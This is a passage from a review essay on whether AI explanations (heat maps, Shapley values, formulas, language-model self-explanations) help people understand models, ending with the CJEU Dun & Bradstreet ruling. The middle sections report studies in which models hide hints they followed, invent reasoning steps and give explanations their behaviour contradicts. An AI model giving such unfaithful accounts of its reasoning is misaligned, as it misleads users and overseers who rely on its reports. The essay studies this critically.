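| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores were split around the average of 69 percent. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants (45 percent) predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With heat maps that were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody predicted more than 15. The errors therefore mainly reduced the number of people who did well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

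The effect of small errors is less clear. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85 percent correctness than at 100 percent, but the true difference could plausibly range from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think differences of about this size are plausible between real explanation methods. Between 70 and 55 percent correctness, they could rule out a drop of 10 points or more, but by then most people's accuracy had little room left to fall.

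The reason so many people failed with a perfect heat map is less clear, since the rule was simple and about a third of the participants reported a technical background. Some seem to have taken the heat map for the whole answer. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, writing, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". An applicant who reads "debt: −3" can also mistake it for a full explanation.

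Good predictions didn't guarantee a correct account of the AI either. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 found no pattern or described only the heat map. Wrong answers included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighted area. These people may have learned which shapes went with which class without being able to put it into words, or they may have learned to use the heat map without forming an accurate idea of the AI. The experiment doesn't show which. The opposite mismatch appeared with heat maps that were 85 percent correct, where only 8 of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted at least 16 answers correctly.

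Participants also rated the explanations. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups whose heat maps were 70 and 55 percent correct, 40 and 37 percent agreed, respectively, although these groups' predictions were barely better than guesses. The ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with prediction accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question) and mostly almost no correlation in the other groups. Even with fully correct heat maps, the ratings were a poor indicator of accuracy among people who predicted badly, though these subgroups were small. Developers could therefore rely on users' ratings to some extent if they already knew that their explanations were correct, but they usually don't know this with a real network.

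### Heat maps for real networks

Every participant in this experiment got a heat map, so it can't show whether heat maps are better than no explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had made that comparison with real image classifiers and 1,150 people. Participants saw images together with a network's answers. Most also saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods, but one group got no heat maps, and another got maps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, which didn't depend on the network. All participants then predicted the network's answers for new images without heat maps. This test is closer to the applicant's position, because the bank explains the applicant's refusal but not the neighbour's approval.

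The results depended heavily on the task. One network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen no heat maps predicted its answers correctly 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for people who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM. For a network that sorted leaves, which is hard for non-botanists, people were right 78.6 percent of the time without heat maps and between 79.5 and 86.3 percent with them. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, they were right 58.8 percent of the time without heat maps and between 54.1 and 62.6 percent with them, and over the three rounds no method did better than giving no explanation. Colin and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that the network misclassified half of them.

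A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. For the huskies, the location reveals most of the rule, because a person who notices the highlighted snow can guess the rest. If a heat map highlights a dog's head, the network might be responding to the ears, the fur or the colour. Colin and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Measures of a heat map's complexity, and of how hard it was to tell which features were responsible, seemed to predict the failures better than faithfulness scores did. None of the faithfulness scores predicted which methods would help people.

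This seems to contradict Baer's result, in which correctness mattered a good deal. But Colin and colleagues compared existing methods, whose heat maps also differ in sharpness and complexity, while Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting and moved it far. Large errors may well prevent people from learning, while differences in faithfulness between popular methods may matter less than how readable their heat maps are.

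Heat maps may also help least when the network makes a mistake, which is when people need them most. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who had seen heat maps correctly predicted an image classifier's output 60.7 percent of the time. When the network had failed to recognise something in the picture, they were right only 43.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have expected the network to recognise whatever they could see.

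### Showing people the whole model

A heat map leaves out most of what a model computes, so perhaps people need a more complete explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested the most complete explanation possible, the model's whole formula. The model predicted New York apartment prices using a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same prediction for each apartment, so only the presentation differed.

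In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Seeing a correct and complete explanation with only eight terms had apparently made the model harder to predict.

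Understanding the model better didn't lead to better decisions either. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by following it closely. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The formula showed how much the model added for each bathroom, yet people who could see it were less likely to correct these mistakes.

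The likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they were introduced to the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared, even though the note did not explain the model. A loan officer who has to catch a model's mistakes might similarly gain more from a warning that an application is unusual than from a longer explanation of the score.

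### Confidence before and after a test

The participants who did worst in these experiments often had no way of knowing it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this overconfidence with a lending task, using a procedure based on Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on an online platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's default risk. Each detail of a request was coloured according to its Shapley value, red if it raised the risk above the average of 32 percent and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also load more requests and invent borrowers to see the AI's predictions. The AI was a collection of 100 decision trees that used only seven features.

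In the larger of two studies, 107 people worked alone online and repeatedly rated their understanding on a 7-point scale.

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

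Most of the questions asked which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers it considered the most or least risky. Participants got 2.66 of the eight right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The explanations had raised their confidence, but seeing their results lowered it to below its initial level. In the other study, a moderator watched 40 participants by video call. These participants took more time but still got only 2.85 questions right on average.

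Unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, the people who worked alone online did not significantly lower their ratings of their understanding after writing an explanation. They lowered them significantly only after seeing their scores, and a bad score would discourage most people. In the moderated study, writing the explanation lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. It seems clear that people overrated their understanding, but less clear that explaining the AI would reveal this to someone reading a bank's letter at home. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without explanations, so they can show that the Shapley values taught people little, but not exactly how much.

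They suggest that people drew general rules from a few cases. A Shapley value reduces a feature's effect on one prediction to a single number, so it doesn't show whether that effect depends on other features, as the effect of income does in the loan network.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can therefore read an explanation correctly and still form false beliefs if they don't notice what it leaves unspecified. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Yueqing Xuan and colleagues tested whether 200 mostly lay participants understood what several types of explanation showed and what they left unspecified. Far fewer participants recognised what an explanation left unspecified than understood what it showed, and those who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident.

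People often mistake a counterfactual for a statement about which factor matters most. An applicant who reads "with a debt of £13,300 you would have got the loan" may conclude that the bank cares mainly about debt. That doesn't follow, and an income of £50,000 would also have changed the decision. Because such explanations are short and easy to understand, nothing prompts readers to doubt their inference.

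A bank could list everything its explanation leaves open, but the list would have no natural end. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. An attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would have changed the prediction, but a patient who sees only this may conclude that cholesterol hardly matters. With both, the patient can see what drove the prediction and what would change it.

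Xuan and colleagues choose a pair of explanations by taking the amount of understandable information in the second and subtracting what the first has already conveyed. The result should be large, but the overlap shouldn't be zero, because readers need some shared information to connect the two. By this standard, a counterfactual pairs poorly with a set of decision rules, which largely repeats it, and with a ranking of features for the whole model, which has too little to do with the individual case.

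They had not yet tested such pairs on people. The apartment-price experiments give some reason for caution, because adding true information made people worse at predicting the model. A pair can also leave the same gap as its parts, since an attribution and a counterfactual together still wouldn't tell the refused applicant what the bank would decide for the neighbour.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, had more success by telling people exactly where an explanation stops applying. Their participants learned about two related models, such as one for the risk of heart disease and one for diabetes, each explained as a weighted sum. Instead of giving people a second set of weights, Wang and colleagues showed them how to get the new weights from the old ones, for example by multiplying some by a factor. Body mass index might keep its weight for diabetes, while chest pain, a better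 sign of heart disease, would get a smaller one. Few weights changed, so participants had little to memorise.

People who saw these explanations understood the second model better than people who saw separate explanations or an explanation of only one model. They also remembered the weights better and could say how the models differed, but the method took more mental effort. The experiment shows that an explanation can teach lay users something they can apply to new cases, although a weighted sum is much simpler than most networks.

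### Data scientists and doctors

Training in machine learning doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists and machine learning engineers using popular interpretability tools. The participants tended to take the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had similar trouble with conflicting attributions.

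Knowing the subject may be more useful than knowing about AI. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with an AI's help and sometimes gave them deliberately wrong explanations. These lowered accuracy, particularly for people who knew little about birds. A birdwatcher can notice that an explanation mentions the wrong kind of beak. Nobody could use prior knowledge this way with Baer's curves, which were designed to be meaningless.

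Experts can also gain from good explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which medical professionals assessed 50 images with an AI's help. Those who also saw explanations had significantly higher balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases. The benefit remained after accounting for participants' time in the job, computer skills and decision speed.

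But this experiment measured whether the professionals judged the images correctly, not whether they could predict the AI. A doctor who looks at a highlighted spot and recognises a lesion has benefited from the explanation by applying existing medical knowledge, and may know as little about the network as before. A refused applicant has no comparable knowledge to apply to "income: +2". So although experts also misread explanations, non-experts are less able to make up for an explanation's faults.

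### What the averages compare

Averaging may help make sense of these conflicting results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified items such as reviews or images. Effects are differences between group averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People who got an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, with an effect of 0.52. The effect was 0.09 when the comparison group got the prediction without an explanation.

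If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with the AI's prediction and explanation outperforms about 70 percent of people who work alone. An effect of 0.09 means that person outperforms about 54 percent of people who see only the prediction, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. Most of the improvement came from the prediction and very little from the explanation.

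Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias (for example, because the researchers hadn't reported how they assigned people to groups) but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The studies also conflicted less than their reputation suggests. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest differed little more than chance would predict.

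Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and read experiments on people working with newer, generative AI systems. The October 2026 version included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

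| Meta-analysis | Who did the task | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | People with AI and explanations | People alone | 0.52 |
| Haag | People with AI and explanations | People with AI but no explanations | 0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with generative AI | People alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with generative AI | People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.35 |

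Much of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from these different baselines. A company could truthfully cite the 0.52 to advertise its explained predictions, while a critic could truthfully say that explanations add almost nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it explained its answers. This doesn't contradict Haag's small effect, because those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments. They also found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. Most of the studies of lay users described here recruited crowdworkers, so their results may somewhat underestimate how much people with a real loan at stake would gain.

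The studies also measure different things. Haag left out every forward simulation experiment, in which people had to predict the model's output, so the 0.09 doesn't reflect them. An explanation can improve one ability without the other, as when the two-feature formula helped people predict the model but not price apartments. Haag's average matters most to a loan officer deciding whether to follow the AI. The prediction experiments are more relevant to the applicant, who has no such decision to make.

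Finally, few studies give people much chance to learn. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), participants in a typical experiment attend a single session, without practice and without finding out whether their answers were right. The paper found ten studies that gave feedback during the main task, on subjects including basketball games and baggage X-rays. Baer's participants had 20 practice curves with the AI's answer to each, whereas a refused applicant normally gets one letter about one decision. With that practice and fully correct heat maps, almost half of Baer's participants learned to predict the AI's answers well.

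## Explanations that language models write in plain words

A language model can explain a prediction in ordinary sentences, answer follow-up questions and rephrase whatever the reader didn't follow. This seems to remove much of the difficulty lay people had with heat maps and attributions. A bank could offer the refused applicant a chat window to ask about the neighbour, instead of sending "income +2, debt −3".

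A language model can explain its own output, as when someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer. It can also explain a different model. For example, the bank's chatbot could look up the loan network's scores and put them into words. Either way, the explanation has to be true enough for the reader's purpose, and the reader has to learn something from it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Children learn this method at school, but when the researchers traced the calculation, they found that the model had used a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

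The network worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at a total near 92. The other path handled only the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

Claude's explanation therefore describes a correct way to add, but not the way the network did it. Its first step resembles the last-digit path, since both use 6 and 9, but the researchers found no carried 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. The explanation and the method therefore need not match.

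Tracing the paths was difficult because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the team's solution, a replacement model that imitates the network's MLP blocks using more interpretable parts called features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team used 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. To learn what the arithmetic features did, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how strongly the features influenced each other and the answer, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

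The result so far described only the replacement model, so the team also intervened in Claude itself. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count from 1959, so the missing year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that such features supply the last digit.

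The method leaves out a lot. The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly, and the team can't interpret the difference. They also copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. We can therefore be less sure that Claude doesn't carry a 1 than that it uses the two paths. It could carry a 1 in the part they didn't trace, though the traced paths already lead to 95. And because several circuits can fit one network, the two paths may not be the only correct description.

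Claude gave this explanation after its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, as a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer, but they still aren't reliable explanations of it. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step Claude had written down, the square root of 64, inside the network. For the cosine of a large number, Claude's written steps included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When Claude was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

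### Whether a model mentions the hint it followed

Tracing takes hours of human work even for a short prompt, so most tests of written reasoning use a faster method. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention this.

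Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such influences significantly more often than other models. The rates were still low in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports these rates and applies a similar test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases.

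| Model | Study | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

A model's size made little difference to how often it acknowledged a hint, but the kind of hint mattered. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, the professor 53.9 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent. A user's opinion mentioned in a question probably influences a model more like the professor's hint does.

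These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in Young's test as in Anthropic's, and he suggests that his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may explain the difference. He also scored every case in two ways. One used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other began with a keyword search and accepted any mention of it. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9 percent and the second 97.3 percent. A model can write that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds, and researchers must decide whether this counts as faithful. The test can also be unfair to a model, because it counts the model as influenced even if it switched to the hinted answer for an unrelated reason.

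The final answer may matter more to lay users than the reasoning, which they may never read. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A more ordinary explanation may be that final answers usually argue for a conclusion and leave out how the model reached it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer gets a justification for it but doesn't learn what caused it.

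Training may make written reasoning more faithful, and *CRoS* (2026) describes a method intended to do this. In one of its examples, all seven models compared switched from the right answer to a number sequence problem to a wrong one given in a hint. Models trained in other ways often invented a plausible route to the hinted answer, while the one trained with the new method was more explicit about the hint. It still gave the wrong answer, but a reader would have had a better chance of noticing why. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the model is this explicit.

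### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore used forward simulation, with language models instead of people making the predictions. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

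(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the score is 10/30, or about 33 percent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as health and income. The scores ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent, so every model's explanations contained some useful information.

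To find out where this information came from, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3 points for four other families of models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitute explanations worked almost as well, even though they came from models with no access to what the first model had computed. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a sensible reason that fits the answer, perhaps because models judge such cases in similar ways.

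Such a reason can also be wrong. In about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

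People can benefit from these explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a "robot's" answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one more accurately when they could read its explanation. With language models as judges, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. These questions are about general knowledge, however, so a reader can learn a relevant fact from the explanation and apply it to the next question, which is harder for an applicant to do with a credit score.

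Reading the network's internal states doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B got the range of a random-number function wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The misleading names had apparently caused the error.

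Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict the effects of such edits. Some versions of the agent had tools that read the model's internal activity, including one that describes it in ordinary language. These versions predicted no better than one that only read the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the tool that wrote in ordinary language explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Training was more successful. Models trained on the results of these experiments became better at predicting how an edit would change their own answers, even in a type of test they hadn't trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to a lay person, had mixed results.

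### Chat assistants and written text for other models

A bank's chat assistant could look up facts about a separate credit model, so it wouldn't have to explain itself. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant of this kind with 42 people whose jobs involved business decisions. The separate model predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, time of day and season. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds.

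All participants saw the model's predictions and graphs of how each feature affected those predictions. One group could also ask a chat assistant questions, while the other had fixed written answers to common questions. After practising on 16 cases with feedback, participants predicted rentals for new cases without the assistant or the written answers. They then answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

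| Measure | Chat assistant | Fixed answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (the model) |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about its weak points | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

The average error across both groups was 99.31, so people clearly beat the model, but the two forms of help didn't differ significantly on any measure. The experiment can't show that either form helped, because no group worked without help. Participants already knew that few people cycle in strong winds, and the feedback showed them where the model was wrong. Half of the practice cases were ones the model had predicted badly.

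Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much. But with only 42 people, the true difference in error could plausibly range from about 10 rentals in favour of the chat assistant to about 15 in favour of the fixed answers. They also mention earlier studies in which people answered questions about a model faster and showed better understanding with a chat interface. The findings may differ partly because looking something up in a conversation is easier than remembering it once the assistant is no longer available.

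Conversation may also make people less critical. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversation with a dashboard of charts. According to Kruschel and colleagues, this work suggests that users are more satisfied with conversation and find information faster, but that both interfaces encourage overreliance (accepting an AI's recommendations too readily). One suspected cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, which a language model's fluent writing could strengthen. A refused applicant who relies too much on the AI could accept a decision that they had good reason to contest.

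Text beside a chart can have a similar effect on confidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at seven XAI charts, with and without explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised their average rating of their own understanding of how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used XAI tools gained the most. But the study didn't test whether this feeling of understanding was justified, and in Baer's and Chromik's experiments it often wasn't.

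Some of the text also gave people reasons for confidence that had nothing to do with understanding. For a heat map of a faulty circuit board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the researchers' instructions to include accuracy improvements and added that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system judged this board. Perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, the largest rise among the seven charts. Participants spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with the extra text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

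### When an explanation can differ from the computation

One could reply that an explanation can be useful without matching the computation, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are not strictly true. Claude's explanation is better than the traced one for a child who wants to know why 36 + 59 is 95, because the child learns a method that always works and can use it to check the answer. The explanation also predicts Claude's answers to other sums, as long as Claude adds correctly.

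The explanation is less useful to someone who wants to know which sums Claude will get wrong. If Claude carried digits, it should make more mistakes in sums with many carries, but if it combines an estimate with a last digit, it should make mistakes when the estimate falls halfway between two candidates. For example, an estimate of 90 for a total ending in 5 is equally close to 85 and 95.

Suppose a chat assistant tells the loan applicant that their debt was too high. This leaves out the hidden units, but it is still good advice if paying off some of the debt would change the decision. If the model had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, the applicant would waste money by following this advice and might miss a possible ground for complaint. So a plain-word explanation works when it agrees with the model on the cases the reader will use it for, and somebody has checked that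 it does. It fails when the reader wants to know whether the model used something it shouldn't have, because a simplified account may leave that out.

The reply also holds when readers can judge the reasons for themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a language model could list the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can weigh this evidence without believing that it describes how the model works. A refused loan applicant can't do the same, because they are asking why the bank's model refused the loan, not whether the reasons are sensible.

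Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that an unfaithful explanation of the model itself isn't safe when people need to act on it. They recommend using language models to translate the results of established XAI methods, then verifying the translation, since it can omit or invent causes. The bank could also rerun its model with a lower debt before advising an applicant to reduce theirs. Karvonen's investigations each involved several such experiments and cost only one or two dollars, but an applicant without access to the model can't run them.

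### A model that teaches people about itself

A chat assistant that only answers questions depends on the user to notice what they have misunderstood. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that models should take the initiative. The model would hold a conversation over many turns and keep track of what the user knows and gets wrong, as a good teacher would, while the user gradually learns how the model behaves. They value this understanding for its own sake, not just because it helps with trust or debugging.

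For example, an assistant might notice that the applicant has taken "a debt of £13,300 would have been enough" as a general rule. It could then ask what the applicant would expect for the neighbour with the higher income, and correct their answer. Kim and colleagues give their own hypothetical examples, including a chess program that works out which ideas a player has mastered and sets puzzles that go slightly beyond those ideas.

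One objection they discuss is that a conversation produces nothing other people can examine, so they suggest ending it with a written summary. Another is that a deceptive model could mislead the user, and they concede that methods which inspect the network directly may be better when the stakes are high. They also imagine researchers altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed, then comparing its explanation with the actual changes.

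The objection most relevant to Claude's addition is that a model may be unable to explain correctly why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues accept this, but they hope the user can work out the reasons with the model by asking what it would do in hypothetical cases. This would be safer if somebody also ran those cases, because a model's predictions about itself can be wrong.

They suggest using forward simulation after the conversation to test whether the teaching works, though comparisons would be harder because every conversation is different. Kruschel's experiment included a similar test, and the assistant did no better than the fixed answers. But the assistant mostly waited for questions and participants made only modest use of it, so the result is weak evidence against an assistant that takes the initiative.

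## What courts and companies ask of an explanation

A bank can choose whether to offer its customers a patient chat assistant, but some laws require companies to explain certain decisions to the people affected. Courts and regulators then have to decide what counts as an explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details, saying that its algorithm was a trade secret.

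An Austrian court found in a final decision that the company had broken the GDPR. When CK tried to enforce the decision, the Administrative Court in Vienna was unsure what the company had to do in practice. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2022, and the CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *CJEU Issues Judgment On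 Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025).

The Court reached this conclusion partly by considering what the information is for. The consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that the judges compared the language versions of "meaningful information" and looked at the GDPR's general requirement for plain language. They also pointed out that the GDPR lets people express their view on an automated decision and contest it. People can't do this effectively if they don't know how the company reached the decision.

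A hospital could not satisfy this ruling by giving a patient its network's weights, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the weights are an explanation. The judges were deciding what people are entitled to receive, and not every explanation meets that standard.

CK's case was also odd because her credit score was good. The Court held that if the result Dun & Bradstreet reported to her differed from the one it had used, the company had to explain the difference too. A clear and accurate explanation of the reported score would therefore not have been enough if the phone operator had received a different one.

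### What each explanation of the loan refusal would be worth

One can apply the Court's standard to the explanations a bank might send the refused loan applicant, although the Court didn't discuss Shapley values or circuits.

| What the bank sends | What the applicant gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a large network | The complete calculation | Any chance of following it |
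| A description of every step | The same calculation in words | Brevity |
| "Income +2, debt −3" | The names of the data used | How the bank used them, and the baseline |
| "With a debt of £13,300 you would have got the loan" | A change that would have altered the result | The fact that income counted too |
| "Earlier borrowers with such debts often failed to repay" | A reason for the bank's policy | How the policy applied to this application |
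| A chat assistant's account | Plain words and answers to questions | Assurance that the bank really decided this way |

The counterfactual comes closest to what the Court recommended. According to the blog post, a company must explain how different data would have changed the result, but the press release says only that doing so could be appropriate. Either way, a single counterfactual wouldn't be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which data the company used.

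Some attributions could fail even on that point. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a version of SHAP gave credit to an input the model never used. An applicant who received such an attribution would have a false answer to the simplest question the Court wants answered. LIME has a similar problem, because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied" and LIME describes a surrogate model.

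The bank could meet the whole standard for the small loan network in one sentence: "We subtract your debt from your income, then subtract twice any debt above £10,000, and lend if at least £10,000 is left." The applicant could use this rule to check the refusal and to work out why the bank approved the neighbour. The rule is the network's formula in words, so the Court's objection must be only to formulas that people can't follow.

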